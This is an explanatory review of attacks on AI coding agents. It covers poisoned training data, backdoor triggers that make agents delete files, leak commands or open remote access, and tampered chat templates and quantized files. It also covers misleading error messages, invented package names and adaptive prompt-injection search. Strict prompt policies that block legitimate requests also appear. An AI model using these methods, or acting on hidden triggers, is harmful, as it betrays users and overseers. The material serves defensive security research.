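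Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates higher than they would be in a single session. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², which is about 93% when *p* is 8%. The average success rate per attempt behind the 92.7% figure must therefore be at least about 8%, but it could be much higher if some prompts nearly always work and others never do. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an attacker gets many attempts across many users and needs only one success.

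The 0.1% dose was also roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts, in a single training run. The 250-document result therefore shows that very little poison can plant a simple behavior, but it doesn't establish that so little could take over a finished agent.

The poisoned agents passed ordinary tests. Without the trigger, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and after pretraining their average benchmark score was within a point of the clean models'.

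### Backdoored coding models

An attacker who publishes a whole model can use far more poisoned training data than one who can only post on the web. Syros and colleagues acted as the first kind of attacker, using two open-weight models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned the models on records of coding tasks and put the trigger in tool results. In testing, the agents encountered the trigger in a file's name or contents during a harmless task, such as looking for unfinished work in a repository.

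The table gives the attack success rate in five repositories unlike the training data. An attack counted as successful only if the harness ran the tool call and the call had the intended effect. The percentages in the headings are ratios of poisoned to clean examples.

| What the trigger made the agent do | 4B, 25% poison | 4B, 50% poison | 9B, 25% poison | 9B, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
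| Install a hook that leaks every command run | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open the machine to a remote connection | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Even with the lower dose, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks like those in training. The models had learned the trigger but did not reliably apply it in new settings. False alarms occurred in only one of the twelve conditions, where they averaged 5%.

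The backdoor depended on poisoned examples in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it had noticed the trigger and would act on it. Without those statements, the attack's success rate with the command-leaking hook in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% on the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero on the larger. Someone reading the agent's reasoning could therefore have caught this attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless.

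Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, so the researchers then briefly trained them on ordinary tasks with reinforcement learning. The 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, fell from 42.9% to 38.1% with the backdoor and recovered to 40.9% after the extra training. On a set of terminal tasks, it ended at 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. The 9B model did not recover on SWE-bench Verified. Its score stayed near 47%, compared with 54.3% originally, partly because it often ran out of time. The extra training barely affected the backdoors, which still succeeded 96.2% and 83.8% of the time.

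The attack also worked outside Claude Code, the harness in which the researchers had built the training examples. In one comparison, the attack's success rates against the two models were 97.0% and 91.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex, which has a different format for shell commands. In another version, the backdoor also required a tool that only Claude Code offers. It succeeded 62.8% and 95.0% of the time with the tool present and never without it. The trigger also produced no successful attacks in Pi, although the 9B model made the malicious call there in 2% of trials without the trigger.

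*Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a backdoor that needs a sequence of triggers, starting with a phrase in the user's request and continuing with things the agent finds as it works. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in the field from using odd-looking tokens as triggers to using phrases that fit naturally into legitimate input.

### Clean data that makes the poison work

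*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data, although one would expect it to weaken that effect or at worst leave it unchanged.

A model can pass on traits to another copy of itself through unrelated data. Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. Another fresh copy, fine-tuned on the combined lists, answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

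Longer training was not the reason. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%.

The likely reason is that every poisoned list appears with the name Michael, so the model could associate German with either the number task or the name. The number task is more prominent, so training strengthens that association more. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the model doesn't answer them in German. The clean lists involve the same task without the trait, so training on them as well leads the model to associate German with the name instead.

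Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data, with *q* = 0, leaves it at 0.03.

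The effect also appeared in a case closer to coding agents. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading under a system prompt that openly asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the examples were instead the model's own honest answers to similar tasks. The rate did not rise under a normal system prompt. With unrelated math problems in place of the honest answers, the rate was 6.0%.

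These experiments used small models and did not measure tool calls. The formula also fails to predict that a large enough amount of poisoned data sometimes works alone, as 50,000 lists did on another model. But the result undermines a natural safety check, training a model on a suspicious dataset alone to see what happens. Syros and colleagues created contrast deliberately by pairing each poisoned example with a clean copy that lacked the trigger, so that the model would not react to tool results in general.

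### Templates and compressed models

A model file can carry a backdoor even if its weights are clean. GGUF, a popular format for sharing open-weight models, packs the weights together with the chat template, a small program that runs every time the model receives input. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to such templates. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the system text. Without the phrase, the template's output was identical to the original's.

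In one demonstration, the phrase was something a developer might naturally write when asking for release-quality code. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, did the requested work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script in the web page it was building, without mentioning it. The researchers ran five trials with the phrase and five without, and found nothing unusual in the files from the trials without it. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 69% for gpt-oss-20b, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. A defense that marks off untrusted tool output made no measurable difference, because the instruction arrived as system text.

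This is a harness-level flaw by the tests used for GhostApproval, because restoring the original template removes it. Developers can compare a downloaded template with the one the model's maker published, but many organizations legitimately customize their templates, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. An attacker can also disguise the added lines to evade scanners that look for known patterns. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about the altered files. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running local models, had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues published.

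Attackers can also hide misbehavior that appears only after a model is quantized. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. If a format can store only multiples of 0.1, then 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44 all become 0.4. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, exploited this rounding in GGUF's compressed formats. They trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehavior away while keeping the weights within ranges that would probably round to the same stored values. The full-precision model behaved well, but compressing it brought the misbehavior back.

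A scanner found no vulnerability in 71.5% of the code written by the original Llama-3.1-8B. For the tampered version at full precision, that share was 100%. The tampered version also did slightly better on a standard programming test, so it looked like an improvement. When it was compressed, the share fell to between 11.3% and 44.4% across nine formats, with no trigger needed in the input.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that such attacks rely on security teams testing the full-precision model before users compress it. Testing the exact file that will run removes this weakness. Add-ons need testing too, since *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack carried entirely by a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, that leaves the trusted base model unchanged. Egashira and colleagues could also undo their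 attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before compression, but the right amount differed tenfold between two models, and too much noise made the model worse.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Defenders can look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) treats this as an optimization problem of finding the string that makes a model's replies most malicious. This requires scoring maliciousness, which is difficult if the harmful action is a tool call that would be normal in another project. A method in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) searches for a trigger and its output together, then scores a suspect model by how often that trigger produces that output when added to harmless prompts.

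Microsoft (2026) narrowed the search for triggers by using what the model had memorized from its training data. When prompted with tokens from the chat template, backdoored models tended to reproduce pieces of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this text and ranks them by three signs of a real trigger: it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the output much more predictable, and often still works when part of it is missing.

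Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the code varies from one program to the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

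The approach may fail if the trigger is a theme or tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory idea on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote unprompted, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Activation analysis checks a model's internal activations for signs of a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, although the researchers built the probes without using the trigger. Such probes could stop an attack in progress, but only if the model is being monitored when the trigger appears. The same signal may also not exist in other models or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe. Finding the signal doesn't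 show how to remove the behavior, either. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's behavior. Suppressing certain other features did stop the triggered behavior.

Backdoors remain difficult to remove when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the backdoors in Syros and colleagues' study intact, and clean training after pretraining did not eliminate those in Hu and colleagues' study. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from training the model to behave well while disturbing its internal activations. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair for quantization backdoors that uses only harmless inputs and assumes the defender doesn't know whether the model is compromised.

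Given these limits, it matters where a model and its data came from. Developers can get weights and templates from the original maker and compare them with the published versions, which would expose tampering by a redistributor. This does not help if the maker's own training data was poisoned. Hu and colleagues note that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poisoned data, and Clarke and colleagues' results mean that examples that look harmless individually may be harmful in the full dataset. According to Syros and colleagues, there is no established procedure to certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

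### Known cases

These studies tested backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves, and none identified a deployed coding model that an attacker had backdoored. DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code in response to politically sensitive prompts, which resembles the effect of a backdoor trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to do this. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because a successful backdoor passes ordinary tests and outsiders rarely see a commercial model's training data.

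## Repository content that makes a harmful action look like routine work

Suppose the date test fails with a message that a configuration file is missing, followed by the command that creates it. A good coding agent will usually run the command, because error messages, logs and setup notes are its main evidence about what is wrong. It may do this even when it correctly identifies the text as tool output. An attacker who can write such text can make a harmful action look like the fix without impersonating the user.

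The instruction hierarchy gives little protection here, because an agent that doesn't follow instructions in tool output still has to rely on the information in it, which can include a false diagnosis.

### False advice from a failing test

*CARI* (Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection), published in October 2026, studies this problem in software that several developers build together. One developer runs the backend, which stores and serves the application's data, while another developer's agent works on code that uses it. The backend can legitimately report its own failures, but its owner has no authority over the files and keys on the other developer's machine. The agent can access those files and keys, and it reads the backend's error messages.

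The researchers built the same to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and asked an agent to repair a failing test. When the agent ran the test, the backend returned an error with a plausible explanation and a harmful recovery step. The ten harmful steps included sending a private key to another server, installing an untrusted package, deleting the agent's history and giving the attacker a way to log in. Five models attempted every combination of language and harmful step 15 times, for 3,000 trials. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, for example if a planted fake key reached the attacker's server.

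The attack succeeded in 2,845 trials, or 94.8%. The rate was 86.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, 95.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it hardly varied between programming languages. The conditions favored the attacker. Newer models have surpassed all five models tested, the simple research harness required no human approval, and the researchers described each harmful step as the only valid way forward.

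Commercial harnesses reduced the success rate but didn't stop the attack. On the Python project, the rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code. Both products deleted the agent's history every time, but they never loosened file permissions or added the attacker's login key. When the researchers described those two goals in more general language, the success rates rose from zero to between 33.3% and 46.7%. The products apparently reacted partly to the wording, not just to what the action would do.

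The location of the advice also made a large difference. For three of the harmful actions, the researchers put the same text in a project document, a log of the failure, or the backend's reply to the test. They told the agent to read that item, so the text always reached its context.

| Where the agent read the advice | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
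| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to the agent's own test run | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The text was the same each time, so its style alone can't explain the difference. A reply to the agent's own action probably looks like direct evidence about that action. But the text read like an error message, so it may have seemed out of place in a document. Advice written like the rest of the document might have worked better there.

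A running backend can also tailor each message to what the agent has already done. In another test, a backend that did this got three models to take three successive harmful steps in every trial.

### Why caution costs useful work

*CARI* also tested two additions to the system prompt. One gave a general warning that tool output may contain unsafe instructions and told the agent to reject harmful requests. The other banned specific kinds of action, such as reading keys, sending local information elsewhere, changing permissions and following prescribed retry loops. To measure how these additions affected legitimate requests, the researchers paired each harmful request with a legitimate one that arrived through the same failing test.

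| Model and addition to the prompt | Attack success | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, specific policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, specific policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning hardly helped Sonnet 4.5 because the model still had to recognize which requests were harmful, and the attack works by making them look harmless. The specific policy removes much of that judgement by banning the action whatever the explanation, but it also blocks people with a good reason to ask for it.

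A coding agent might find a setup instruction to add a public key to the list of keys allowed to log in to a server, with the explanation that a deployment test failed because the server doesn't recognize the key. The key could belong to the project's automated deployment system or to an attacker. The model can't tell which from the key itself, because a public key is a long string of random-looking characters.

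If the two messages are otherwise the same, the model will add either key with the same probability. A stricter prompt can lower that probability only for both keys at once. *CARI* included a pair like this, although its messages were not identical. Under the general warning, Sonnet 4.5 added the attacker's key in 73.3% of trials and the legitimate key in all of them. Under the specific policy, it never added either.

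The gap between the two rates shows how well a model separates legitimate requests from attacks. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap grew from 5.3 points under the warning to 54.7 under the policy, so the policy made the model better at telling them apart, not just more likely to refuse. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap shrank from 22.7 points to 9.4. Under the policy, that model still deleted the agent's history for the attacker in 53.3% of trials, but it never completed a legitimate request to clear old cache files.

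The trade-off disappears when the harmful request has a visible feature that the legitimate one lacks. In one pair, the legitimate request was to rebuild a cache once, while the attacker's was to keep rebuilding and retesting up to 100 times. On both models, the ban on prescribed retry loops stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate rebuilds.

With the login keys, the message doesn't contain the information that would help the agent. The agent could get it by asking the developer or by comparing the key with an approved list that the backend's owner can't edit. Telling the agent to be more careful doesn't give it that information.

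### When the environment misleads the agent

An attacker can also hide a harmful action behind an ordinary-looking setup command. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) warned about this in June 2026. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The software fails on first use, and the error message includes a routine setup command. Claude Code runs it, and a script then fetches the attacker's code from elsewhere and executes it with the developer's permissions.

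The harmful code was never in the repository, so neither a human reviewer nor a scanner would have found it there. Hall and Engelbrecht report one successful demonstration but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work. They recommend that agents show everything a setup command will run, including anything it downloads. This is hard to guarantee because the attacker can change the download after the agent inspects it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also relays their advice that developers treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

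The agent ran the documented setup command and was wrong about what it would do. 0DIN calls this attack indirect prompt injection, although the agent didn't obey a hidden order. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, makes the same distinction about another attack, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code without detecting it. After a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack".

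A confused environment attack differs from a prompt injection in that the model takes a reasonable step towards the user's goal, but its surroundings are not what they seem. *CARI* falls between the two because its error messages contain instructions but work by giving a false diagnosis.

Training a model to ignore instructions in tool output, or filtering those instructions out, can't stop an attack that contains none. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes a package whose harmful code runs as soon as a program loads it. Detectors that look for injected prompts miss this package because the attacker gains control through running code.

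The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed and how often agents flag them. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), when the user asked the agent to run the tests, attacks hidden in repositories succeeded 44.7% of the time and agents raised an alert in 8.2% of cases. When the user asked it to prepare the environment, attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time and agents raised an alert in 30.9% of cases. The difference in success rates remained among agents that had read the hostile file, at 51.3% for running the tests and 26.4% for preparing the environment.

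The study's explanation for the difference between requests is that agents inspect setup files but treat test files as code to run. In its main example, however, the hostile content was in a different file for each request, so which file it was in may account for some of the difference.

### What agents question during setup

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) studies an attacker who can change only a project's files, such as its README or its list of required packages. The researchers gave nine combinations of model and harness the same plain request to set up the project, with no security advice.

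All nine refused in every run to install a package that an error message recommended. This seems to contradict *CARI*, where Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the untrusted package in 93.3% of trials. Bagmar and Saraf also tested Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between the experiments must explain most of the gap.

In Bagmar and Saraf's project, the agent could check the advice against the project itself, which didn't list the recommended package and already contained the module that the package would supposedly provide. In *CARI*, the advice came from a running service and was presented as a fix for the test the agent was working on. Agents seem to question an error message that conflicts with the project's contents but accept one that offers a way to finish the task.

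The agents were much less likely to flag attacks in the project's own files. Almost all of them spotted crude misspellings of package names, but only Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reliably caught an unfamiliar package server hidden in the list of requirements. In 270 runs, no agent refused to install package versions with published vulnerabilities.

Coding agents often had the knowledge to recognize the malicious content they acted on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted server in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a security review, it identified the package in all ten, but the package's code had already run.

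Detection also depended on the harness. Opus 4.8 detected an untrusted server on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 detected an external server in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute these differences to Claude Code's pause before running commands and Copilot's security instructions. But they switched whole harnesses, so other differences between the products may have contributed.

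Specific warnings helped only with the danger they named. A detailed prompt about untrusted sources raised detection of the hidden server from 0% to 93% across three models in Codex, but it didn't help with vulnerable versions. A separate instruction about versions raised detection of those from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10 on Sonnet 4.6.

These prompts may also make agents reject legitimate work, since many companies run private package servers. The harmless controls were a few clean projects, which is too narrow a test to show whether they do.

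### Packages that do not exist

The misleading information can also come from the model itself, which may make up a plausible package name when it can't identify the right package for a job. An attacker can prompt the model, note which made-up names recur, and register malicious packages under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It requires little access because PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, don't review first-time uploads.

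In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. When the models ran without tools, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, did about as well as the others. All five models produced 104 of the same nonexistent names, so one malicious package using such a name could reach several vendors' users. More than half of those names were a single edit away from a real package's name.

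Attackers don't seem to have exploited many of these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had removed.

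Agents also add new packages rarely, which limits the danger. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of agents' pull requests. If each of those added one package and 4% of the names were invented, about five in every 10,000 pull requests would refer to a package that doesn't exist. This estimate leaves out packages that an agent installs while working but never adds to the project.

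### What a registry lookup can settle

An agent that can consult a package registry should invent fewer packages, but there is little evidence on how often current agents still invent them. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, tested agents from mid-2025. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many package names as models working alone, and Cursor with live lookups invented fewer still, though not zero. The study used only ten tasks, chosen because the models had done worst on them. The models would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway, so the comparison may overstate the agents' advantage.

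*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested retrieval, which gives the model relevant reference material before it answers. Across eight models, some of them very small, retrieval cut the share of Python packages that were invented from 24.7% to 11.5%. Agents may do much better on familiar software. When Bagmar and Saraf left a well-known package out of a project's documentation, all seven models worked out its correct name in every run.

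Results for other kinds of download are less reassuring. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend skills. On average, 36.9% of the distinct skills they named did not exist, even though most of the agents could search the web. Searching for an invented name often finds a real product or capability, but that doesn't show that a skill with that name exists. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name 7.8 times out of 10.

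Retrieval cut the rate of invented skills from 40.8% to 3.2%, but much of the improvement came from agents giving no answer. Even the best-defended agent named the right skill only about one time in six.

Invented repository addresses create a similar risk. Users often ask for a project by name alone, so the model has to guess which account owns it. An attacker who controls the guessed address can put hostile content there. In tests reported in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), such content achieved the attacker's aim in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the coding tool.

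A coding agent that gets a package name wrong can catch the mistake by checking whether the package exists, but only until an attacker registers that name. The lookup then succeeds, and the agent installs the malicious package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

A better check also considers who published a package, how old it is and where it comes from. Bagmar and Saraf built one that examines a package's spelling, age, source and known vulnerabilities before installation. It caught ten of the eleven attacks they designed it for. It missed the package recommended by an error message, which all nine agents had refused to install. That package exists on PyPI, and only the project's own files showed that it didn't belong. The check's spelling and source rules wrongly flagged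 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, but false alarms are probably more common among new and obscure ones.

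## How model flaws are found and measured

A low attack success rate can mean that a model resists attacks or that the tester's attacks were weak. To tell which, a reader has to know where the attacks came from and whether the attacker could learn from failed attempts. Some testers replay a fixed list of attacks, some build programs that search for new ones, and some pay hundreds of people to invent them.

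### Fixed benchmarks and scanners

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are fixed benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks and hostile text. Each AgentDojo test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as emailing an outsider. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see which tasks, if any, the agent completed. AgentDojo therefore measures usefulness as well as safety, since an agent could avoid being hijacked simply by doing nothing.

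*CodeIPI*, from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the idea to coding agents. It places fake secrets in an isolated container with no network access and gives the agent 35 tasks with an injection and 10 without. It also records whether an agent that resisted an injection explicitly flagged it. The institute reports no false alarms on any model, but 10 harmless tasks are a weak test of that. A model that raised false alarms on a quarter of harmless tasks would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in 10.

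Scanners automate this kind of testing. Besides checking for glitch tokens, garak sends a model stored attack prompts and scores the replies with a set of detectors. This can reveal known flaws in a new model, but not flaws that none of the stored prompts test for.

Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing two versions of an agent, but they are much less useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini, and it never worked. When they had a program revise the attack after each failure, it succeeded in 75% of their test cases.

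### Searching for an attack

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works, and uses the best ones to propose more. The methods differ mainly in how they generate candidates and how much access to the model they need.

Gradient search needs the most access. Let *x* be the rest of the context, *s* the text the attacker can add, and *y* the output the attacker wants, such as a particular tool call. The search looks for the *s* that minimizes the negative log probability of that output:

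L(*s*) = −log P(*y* | *x*, *s*) = −Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of *y*. The loss is about 9.2 when the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the output, and about 0.7 when it has an even chance.

An attacker can change a token only by replacing it with another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method, uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would reduce the loss most, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. With its original settings, it runs 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to tune a 20-token text.

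Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so outsiders can run this search only on open-weight models. If a service reveals the probabilities of its output tokens, an attacker can still calculate the loss but has to find good swaps by trial and error. If it returns only text, as many services do, the attacker needs another way to score failed attempts, because knowing only that they failed doesn't show which came closest to working. In one of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, a second language model rated from 1 to 10 how close each attempt had come.

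That attack was an evolutionary search. It kept a pool of promising texts and asked a language model to rewrite them based on the target's responses, using up to 800 queries per test case. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model. For each target, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and training then made it more likely to use the tactics that had scored well. Both methods work on ordinary text, and the researchers recommend them over gradient search, which they consider unreliable for language models.

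An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the scoring. Against one defense, the reinforcement-learning attacker found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but gave little evidence of whether the defense worked, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The twelve defenses in the study were of four kinds: special prompts, further training, separate detectors, and checks that depend on a secret the attacker doesn't know. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

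Two of the prompting defenses are easy to add to any agent. Spotlighting marks off part of the context with delimiters and tells the model how to treat it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't overlook it. Attack success rates against them were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attack, but 95% or higher with evolutionary search on three of the four models tested.

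| Model | No defense, fixed / search | Spotlighting, fixed / search | Prompt Sandwiching, fixed / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% rate was measured on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. The rate there was only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack.

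The exception is GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the prompting defenses add no robustness. They expect that a larger search budget would raise the success rate on this model, which is plausible because they ran the search only once per test case and its results vary a lot between runs. But a defense that makes an attacker search longer is useful to a developer, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

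Training against known attacks held up no better. In one case, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded mostly by making its text resemble a system prompt, a form of role spoofing it had found by itself. PIGuard did best of the four detectors, but the search still beat it 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another defense, MELON, looks for tool calls that the agent would make even without the user's request. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

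The study left out defenses that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the test attacks would certainly fail against them. Its results therefore concern defenses that depend on a model's judgement. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, and its tasks involved office work, travel and messaging.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar result when testing 21 defense configurations for agents that operate websites. The attacker knew how each defense worked and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. Web agents that work from screenshots differ from coding agents, but the defenses were again prompts, detectors and checks on each action.

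### Agents that attack agents

Searching from scratch for every test case is wasteful, because lessons from beating one agent are usually useful against the next. Training can store these lessons in an attacker model's weights, but the results tend not to transfer to other targets, and each new target may require tens of thousands of queries.

*Agent Against Agent*, published in August 2026, stores the experience as written notes instead. The system, called PIMiner, consists of several language model sessions coordinated by ordinary code. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, describe a loop with three stages:

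- A router reads summaries of the attack strategies in a library and picks up to three that suit the task and the target model.
- An attacker writes an injection, sees whether it worked, works out why it failed and tries again, up to ten times. It also sees a digest of what has worked on other tasks against the same model.
- A digester reviews all the attempts, adds new strategies to the library, and notes where existing ones fail.

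The library starts with no strategies. Wang and colleagues added strategies by attacking four models (GPT-5, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), then froze the library and tested the system on nine models. The tests used AgentDojo and IPIArena, a set of scenarios from a human competition. The table shows, for four of the models, how often at least one of the ten tries succeeded.

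| Target | Attacked while building the library | IPIArena (21 tests) | AgentDojo (30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The strategies transferred to models that PIMiner had never attacked. On four such models, the library and the digest together raised the average success rate by 18 to 20 percentage points over an attacker whose memory held only its attempts at the current task. The notes also helped other attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used them in a simpler attack program against GPT-4o-mini, its success rate rose from 14% to 52%.

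The test sets are small, and only five of the IPIArena tests involved coding. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are based on one success on each benchmark. With one success in 21, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

PIMiner's low cost may matter more than its exact success rates. Querying the target models while building the library cost about $20, on top of a subscription for the attacking model. Many attackers could afford that, and so could a company that wants to test its own agent.

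In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker model using about as much computation as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In each round, the attacker receives a task and one place it may edit, such as a tool result or a local file. It tests attacks on a copy of the defending model and submits its best one. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

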